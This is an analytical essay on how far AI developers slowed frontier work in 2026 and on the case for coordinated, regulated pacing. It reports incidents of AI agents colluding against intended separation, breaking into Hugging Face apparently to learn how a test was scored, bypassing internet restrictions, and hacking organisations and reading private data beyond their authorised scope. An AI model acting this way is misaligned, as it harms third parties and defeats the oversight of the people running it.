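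Much of what INPO asked for also paid for itself, because a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity. Some AI safety work pays for itself too, such as stopping an agent from deleting customers' files. But a developer earns nothing by waiting an extra six months to train a more capable model.

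## What developers did in 2026 when caution cost them money

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their best models in 2026, even though waiting earns a developer nothing. Because their rivals had not agreed to wait with them, these decisions are the best evidence so far of how much a developer will give up to be careful.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, effective 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

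The old pledge also had an exception. In the 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build something equally dangerous without such safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. A company in a race reasons the same way when it decides that stopping alone would achieve little.

OpenAI included a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more careful than the other developer. Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

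OpenAI's last condition limits how far a less careful competitor can lower its standards. Two companies that both followed it could not lower each other's standards, because neither could become less careful than the other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic began holding back a model called Mythos in the same month that it dropped its pledge, and later described the model as too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay scathing about Anthropic's safety announcements, reports that Amodei said the delay lasted from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

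Amodei gave this estimate in October while defending the company's record, and outsiders can't check it. The delay also protected the public less than it should have, because an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. Still, four months is a long time to hold back a product that competitors can't yet match.

The delay is consistent with the weaker policy. Anthropic believed it was several months ahead, so it could wait for months without falling behind. In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, the leading team can likewise be only as careful as its lead allows. Mythos is therefore good evidence that a leader will give up some of its lead to be cautious, but weak evidence of what a company would do if it were level with its rivals.

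### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

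Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably done it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

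On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. This stage of training has a model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever scores well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

The attack had done so little damage that compensation for Hugging Face can't explain a pause of that size. OpenAI had more to fear from a second attack, which might have been much worse and would have been much harder to excuse.

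The pause did not keep OpenAI's next product off the market for long. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, six days after the large training run restarted. By then, OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model with "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking ability and sold a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

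### Anthropic's break-ins and Opus 5.5

Anthropic announced a similar problem on 30 July. It had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's October prospectus gave more detail about its models' behaviour. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes four models that reached outside computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. While trying to finish an impossible task, one model gained administrator control of someone else's system, changed settings and read a person's private data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

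In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted hacking evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. The next day it released Claude Fable 5.1, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The release did not strictly contradict the essay, since he had also written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic had presumably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before the essay appeared. But the release did nothing to slow the race. In late October, thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available,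 which gave every competitor a reason to hurry.

Amodei also asked for very little in the essay that would hurt Anthropic commercially. He argued that if companies slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The one step Anthropic took alone was to let in outside evaluators, which is inconvenient but doesn't delay a product.

### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

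OpenAI's new precautions soon failed. On 20 September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that training run. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, though both may have contributed.

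OpenAI set no end date for this pause, saying it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. In late October, thezvi was already looking ahead to a GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not expect the pause to last long. At the end of November, a LessWrong commenter guessed, without giving a source, that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks over the autumn.

News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

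OpenAI gave up the extra sales that a better model would have brought, but GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still selling. GPT-6.1 would also have been a bad product for many customers. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts doesn't want it to access anything else, so a purely commercial company might well have made the same decision. The argument that unsafe products do not sell fits this case well because some of the danger fell on the buyers.

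Google continued to release models, putting out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's customers therefore had an alternative supplier.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and better alignment, so that the model would behave more as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the company has not made enough progress by January.

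Freedom Bunker reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Rojas (2026) says in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect existing models, which stayed on sale. Anthropic had added two of these, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Smaller research projects also continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

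Anthropic adopted another rule at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Investors had probably known about the delay for five weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches concludes that this was the same delay, which seems right, since both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model.

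However, the two accounts give different reasons. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it wanted to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying Anthropic or keeping its safeguards. Better security would protect the public from criminals with a stolen model, but it would also protect Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about money would have good reason to pay for it.

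### What the delay cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under Gan's invented figures, a company that waits a month on its own loses $55 billion in expected value, so six weeks would cost it about $75 billion, nearly 4% of its $2 trillion. Anthropic also warned investors that delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors.

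Delaying the training run may postpone dangerous AI by much less than the length of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median estimate is that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even a week would be only a sixth of the delay to the training run.

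The 14-day rule attracted less attention, but Lifland expects it to have a larger effect. If Anthropic followed it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

These delays are small for a company that is speeding up. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A company that moves twice as fast can stop for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

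Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise shows at most that the essay did not alarm investors. It is not good evidence that they reward caution, because they could read about the delay in October, so it should already have affected the price. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was also adding Anthropic that day, which forced index funds to buy.

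### Staff and chips

A delay costs a company less if it can use the time and the computers for something else. Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing power even when it sits idle, but chips not pretraining a new model can serve customers or improve an existing model. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway.

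By the end of November, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were moving. Even 200 people would be less than 4% of the roughly 5,300 staff that thezvi found in the prospectus, though they are a larger share of the people who train models. These employees are expensive, and their old teams will presumably make slower progress without them. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to UA.News.

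The share of computing power that a developer gives to safety would be a better measure of what it is willing to give up, because a chip used for safety research can't train a more capable model or serve a customer. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received close to that amount. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

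Safety's 5% share in Gan's model is an assumption, not a measurement. Even an honest figure would be hard to interpret, because companies can define safety generously. For example, they could count teaching a model to follow instructions, which makes it safer but also helps it sell.

### Fear of damage to the company

If developers are careful mainly because they fear losing money, we would expect them to act after incidents that outsiders can see and trace to them. OpenAI's first pause fits this pattern well. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new rules and lost customers.

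Meta's Muse model hacked a company during testing, and Meta delayed its launch over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, who had dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2016, still implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Evidently, a chief executive can delay a model that hacks others without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

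Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. The delay suggests that developers may not report such incidents promptly when nobody is watching.

Fear of damage can also make a company act after someone else's accident. Amodei urged every frontier developer to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This is good advice for the public, but it also suited a company preparing to sell shares. Six weeks later, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that an accident at any developer could hurt its own business.

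Developers also have to keep their researchers, who can easily find work at a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates exaggerate how much they care about safety in order to fit in. The pressure can still be real, and it may have helped OpenAI's researchers when they objected to GPT-6.1 Astra. It differs from customer pressure because researchers may care about strangers whom the product could harm.

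Almost all of these cases involved break-ins or the theft of a model. A break-in has a victim who can complain and logs that an investigator can follow. None of the pauses was a response to a slow or untraceable harm, such as lost jobs or growing dependence on chatbots. This is what one would expect if companies mostly fear blame, although a hacking agent is also an obvious first thing for a worried researcher to stop.

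### Concern for the public

A developer that cares about other people should sometimes give up more than it would lose in an accident, and should act before anything has gone wrong. The best example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model for months without waiting for a disaster. The November delay is a weaker example because it is shorter and also protects the company's property.

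Neither case rules out self-interest. If Mythos had fallen into the wrong hands, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and a furious government, so it had its own reasons to wait. Separating those reasons from an interest in a functioning society would require knowing how much Anthropic expected to lose from an early release, and the company has not published an estimate.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, which looks like evidence against concern for the public. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the most advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be wrong, even if its leaders cared only about humanity.

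The defence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic could stay in the race and still lose. If it has a one in three chance of finishing first, its participation raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But its participation also makes its rivals hurry, and if that lowers everyone's chance of success by seven percentage points, the benefit is gone. The defence also depends on Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than its competitors, and Shulman warns that people at every company find it easy to believe this of their own.

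Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how he would learn this in time. thezvi also considers Anthropic's record mixed, because the company only sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term. This record seems to fit people who care about the public but are not willing to lose the race for its sake. Anthropic has accepted delays of months when it was ahead, but only weeks when it was not.

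### Caution as a sales pitch

Tech Trenches takes a more cynical view of the November delay. The products that earn money came out on schedule, and only a pretraining run slipped. Outsiders never saw the run's original date and will not see it start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The essay also points out that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising.

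The timing of Amodei's essay is weaker evidence of promotion than it seems. Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Every day from 22 September to the end of November was within 17 days of one of these events, so almost any essay Amodei published that autumn would have appeared to promote something.

The order of events also counts against the cynical view that Anthropic invented the delay to impress investors. If it had, it should have boasted about the delay before selling them $81 billion of shares. Instead, its prospectus listed the delay among the risks, where it could only put buyers off. thezvi thought the whole prospectus played down how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety. A false statement in the prospectus could also have brought shareholder lawsuits, which is why even Tech Trenches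 accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

The companies may have held back out of necessity, which is harder to rule out than the possibility that they invented their reasons. OpenAI could hardly have kept training agents it had failed to contain, and Anthropic may have found that its security was not ready for a more valuable model. Companies often delay products for such reasons without calling it restraint.

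An outside evaluator could check some of this by comparing Anthropic's original training schedule with what its chips did in November and December. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators roughly the access employees have. But thezvi reports that neither has fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about its speed.

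## Why competitors ask to be restrained together

A company that refuses to slow down alone can still sincerely want everyone to slow down. Suppose two AI companies each expect to make $60 billion if both race and $100 billion if both hold back, because holding back makes a disaster less likely. If only one holds back, it makes $40 billion and its rival makes $120 billion. Whatever the rival does, each company makes $20 billion more by racing. So both race and each makes $60 billion, although either would have paid up to $40 billion for a law that stopped both from racing.

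Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call this a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which they wrote at OpenAI. Everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each company believes it does better by not cooperating. Cooperation here means spending enough on safety, security and the study of social effects, and companies that do this can still compete in every other way.

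Suppose a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. It then holds back too if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The left side is what it expects from holding back and the right side is what it expects from racing. Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation, one for each letter:

| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to hold back | *p* is high |
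| Shared upside | Both do well if both hold back | *a* = $100 billion |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs little | *b* = $40 billion |
| Low advantage | Racing against a careful rival gains little | *c* = $120 billion |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both race | *d* = $60 billion |

With these amounts, neither company holds back, however much it trusts the other. But suppose outside inspectors would soon catch a company that raced in secret, which cuts *c* to $90 billion. Each company then holds back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If an accident convinces both that racing would end badly, cutting *d* to $50 billion, each needs to be only half sure. If customers also reward the careful company, raising *b* to $45 billion, one-third is enough.

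Trust is harder to build when the leading companies are close together, because a little extra speed can decide who comes first. It is also harder when they disagree about the danger, because a worried company will expect a less worried one to race. Trust is easier to build when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can answer a broken promise by breaking its own. However, Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a game played only once.

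They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. AI companies would benefit from similar pressure if it applied to all of them, so they should be willing to spend money to get it.

### Barnett's test

In his 2025 exchange with Shulman, Barnett used this reasoning to argue that the companies are not trapped. He said that developers would lobby for a slower pace for everyone if they privately preferred it, and that he saw no such lobbying.

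*The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) reports that OpenAI had proposed making any federal requirements on AI companies voluntary. In 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation on behalf of hundreds of businesses. Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* and called for federal rules, but his proposed rules covered transparency and would not have limited how fast companies developed AI.

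The earlier record is more mixed. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post on OpenAI's website, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also wanted an international agency to inspect the most advanced projects. A year later, despite this support for limits in general, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models.

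A lack of lobbying is also weaker evidence than Barnett suggests. A law that slowed everyone would benefit every developer, including those that had not lobbied for it, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. A company that thinks no such law can pass has little reason to lobby at all, and David Krueger says most AI chief executives are that pessimistic.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

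In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder, he compared these tests to the inspection an aircraft must pass before it flies, and wanted an agency to be able to block or withdraw a model.

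OpenAI published its own plan that month. The company wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, and have it measure recursive self-improvement too. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) complains that the plan reads like a list of obligations but depends on earlier steps that OpenAI left out. Still, OpenAI had moved far from voluntary requirements in a little over a year.

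On 28 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

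The signatories asked for the ability to slow down in case it became necessary. Someone who expected never to need it could still have signed, so the statement does not show that all 1,200 signatories wanted a slower pace in July, though some clearly did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear reaction and said that developers had to coordinate to survive it. Altman said more tentatively that companies "may have to pace" development so that society had time to adapt to new capabilities.

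Amodei went further on 12 September by proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Cheng (2026) summarises them in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. AI companies would first let in outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones.

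His main competitors agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who had not joined the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Those details matter because a company can agree to "pace" development and mean almost anything by it.

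Amodei supplied some on 30 November in the second part of the essay. He proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in Japanese:

1. Developers must assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
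2. A government agency, or testers it approves, must test and audit the models. Authorities can stop a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators must have nearly the same access as employees.
4. A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
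5. A model above a given level of capability must meet matching safety and security standards, or authorities can stop its training or deployment.

The waiting period is the closest thing yet to the lobbying that Barnett said was missing, because it would limit the speed of Anthropic as well as its competitors. It is at least four times as long as the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on its own, which makes sense because a company loses less by waiting when its competitors have to wait too. But the limit is loose, since a developer could still use the wait to improve its next model with human researchers, older AI models and more chips.

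Anthropic now does what Barnett said a trapped company would do. The evidence about the others is weaker. Musk endorsed an essay in a three-word social media post, which did not commit him to anything.

Barnett could also reply that the companies changed their minds. The break-ins of 2026 may have convinced them that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, and made them unhappy with a pace they had been content with in 2025. That would fit his view that disagreements about facts explain the race. This explanation fits OpenAI less well, because two of its current leaders, Altman and Brockman, had already suggested a limit on speed in 2023.

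### Political spending

Political spending is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay is, and the evidence from spending is mixed. In August 2025 Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a political group called Leading the Future, to which he, the venture capital firm a16z and other backers had committed more than $100 million. The group supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York politician who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety.

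Leading the Future says it wants one national framework instead of many state laws, so Brockman could fund it and support a national speed limit without contradicting himself. The money was also his own, not OpenAI's. But a group that campaigns against a politician for sponsoring a safety law makes other politicians less likely to sponsor one.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. In Gan's example, a common rule would raise each company's expected value by more than $1 trillion. A company that believed anything like this ought to spend far more than $20 million to get such a rule. Anthropic may doubt that extra campaign money would change the law, or it may value a slowdown much less than the companies in the model do.

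All of this spending came before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show what Brockman or OpenAI wanted by the end of the year.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop AI models, and Nvidia makes chips.

Gan describes four layers of checks in the accord. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. An internal team will make sure these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will examine them, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

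None of these steps is legally binding. The companies say they are "committed to doing this" and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. A company that breaks this commitment faces no penalty, and nobody has to publish audit results.

The accord could still help by building trust. If an auditor tells a company that its rivals' controls work, the company has less reason to fear that its own caution puts it behind. But the accord leaves every company free to choose its own speed, and Gan argues that each therefore gains as much as before from going faster. Turning the four layers into law would not change that.

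Better safety work might encourage companies to speed up. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 50% more productive. If the companies kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. But lower danger makes speed more attractive, so they raise capability research from 50% to 78% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 59%. That reduction is about a third smaller than it would have been at the old pace.

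### The charge of regulatory capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. On the day of Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, a former AI official in Trump's White House, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, according to Berkowitz. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

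Chinese commentators agreed with him. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits, while smaller companies and later entrants would struggle. For instance, $50 million a year in compliance costs would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Chinese developers are among the companies that would have to catch up, but Liu's point about fixed costs is sound.

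EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, lists other ways a slowdown could benefit the leading companies. It might prevent harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence. It would give companies time to earn back what they have spent on existing models. And if progress was about to slow for technical reasons, citing safety as the reason would make them look better.

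Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative American website, claims the evaluators would not be independent, because money and personal ties connect much of the AI safety field to Anthropic. A law could deal with this by barring evaluators with a financial interest in a developer, or by giving the work to a government agency, which Amodei's second principle allows.

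Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. In the example with the two companies, each truly wants both to hold back, but would still lose $20 billion by holding back alone. Anthropic has since partly met the dare by delaying its next model for at least six weeks.

A better reply to the charge is that the rules would cover few companies. Amodei's five principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high threshold from licences and audits. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and would never come near these thresholds. Only the few well-funded companies about to reach the frontier have reason to complain.

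Companies that want protection from regulation also usually ask for different terms from Amodei's. Brennan and colleagues feared in 2025 that the industry would write a weak federal law and use it to override stronger state laws. They point to Washington state, where Microsoft supported a facial recognition law with optional audits while campaigners wanted to ban the police from using the technology. But in the November essay, which thezvi quotes, Amodei says a federal law should be a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule.

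A rule can make people safer and also help the company that proposed it. Anthropic already pays for a good deal of safety work, so it would gain if the law made less careful competitors pay for such work too. That gain is consistent with the purpose of a common rule, which is to stop a careless company from profiting at a careful one's expense. The details of the rule therefore matter more than Anthropic's motive.

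If a waiting period applied equally to every company near the frontier after each new model, their order would tend to stay the same, which would suit whoever was ahead. If it applied only to the developer of a model that beat all existing ones, that developer would have to wait while competitors caught up. A company trying to protect its lead would want the first version.

### Competition law

The companies could in theory agree among themselves to slow down, without the government. But American antitrust law forbids many kinds of agreement between competitors, and an agreement to hold back better products looks very much like one of them.

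The law has good reasons to restrict agreements between competitors. Two shops that keep undercutting each other are also in a collective action problem, since both would earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. Askell and colleagues explain that a race to neglect safety is different because it harms the public as well as the companies. However, the companies would still have to convince a court that a particular pause was about safety and not profits.

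*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines forms of cooperation such as joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The legal concerns about such cooperation include restricting output, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could stop companies from cooperating. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows.

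Courts judge some agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan notes that, under Justice Department guidance, this approach covers certain joint ventures and standard-setting. It may protect the meetings that the White House accord provides for, though one law firm has warned that even those could raise antitrust concerns. A pause is legally riskier. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in 2026, but Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. The question was still open in November, when Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advised companies on how to reduce the risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

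Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by exempting defined kinds of safety agreement. It could also pass a limit itself, which would make an agreement between the companies unnecessary. American courts have protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when competitors ask for a law that would reduce competition. AI companies can therefore ask the government together for a limit that they might not be allowed to agree on in private. This is an innocent explanation of why they keep turning to Washington. It also makes Sacks's dare harder to meet than it sounds, because each company can lawfully slow down alone but would take a legal risk by promising the others to do so.

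### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A shared rule makes cheating more tempting, because a company that secretly keeps developing while the others pause will pull ahead. Without good inspection, a careful company may be worse off under a rule that only it obeys than under no rule.

The waiting period would be especially hard to check, because an inspector would have to establish that nobody at the company had used a particular model for a certain kind of work. The same model might repair a safety test and speed up the training software, and both jobs would look like ordinary programming.

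thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they have enough force. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a law that only requires tests would change little. Nor does thezvi see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not satisfy on paper. It mentions that Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, alongside it.

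Chips are easier to monitor than research. EconoTimes points out that AI, unlike most software, depends on scarce hardware in large data centres, which governments can monitor and control. An inspector could probably tell whether a company had started an enormous training run. But only someone inside the company could tell whether a smaller computing job was meant to serve customers, improve safety or develop the next model, which is why the evaluators' access matters so much.

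### China and the American government

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democratic countries can slow down. If American companies were nine months ahead, for example, a rule that delayed them by more than nine months would lose them the lead.

Amodei wants to protect America's lead over China. He supports export controls on advanced chips, and thezvi lists three bills on the subject that he wants Congress to pass. Slower Chinese progress would give American companies more time for safety work, but it would also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Analysts quoted in Global Times see the proposed slowdown as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Asked about Amodei's warnings, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI.

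The American government has reasons to resist a slowdown. In September, Trump rejected calls for one because he feared losing ground to China. The economy also depends heavily on AI investment. Martin cites a projection in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that this investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown at a few companies could affect the whole economy. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay. A president who worries about growth and the stock market may therefore want the race to continue even when the companies' leaders don't.

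Politicians of both parties have begun to think that restraining AI could win them votes, and Democrats will take over Congress in January 2027. A bill that limited the speed of AI development would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
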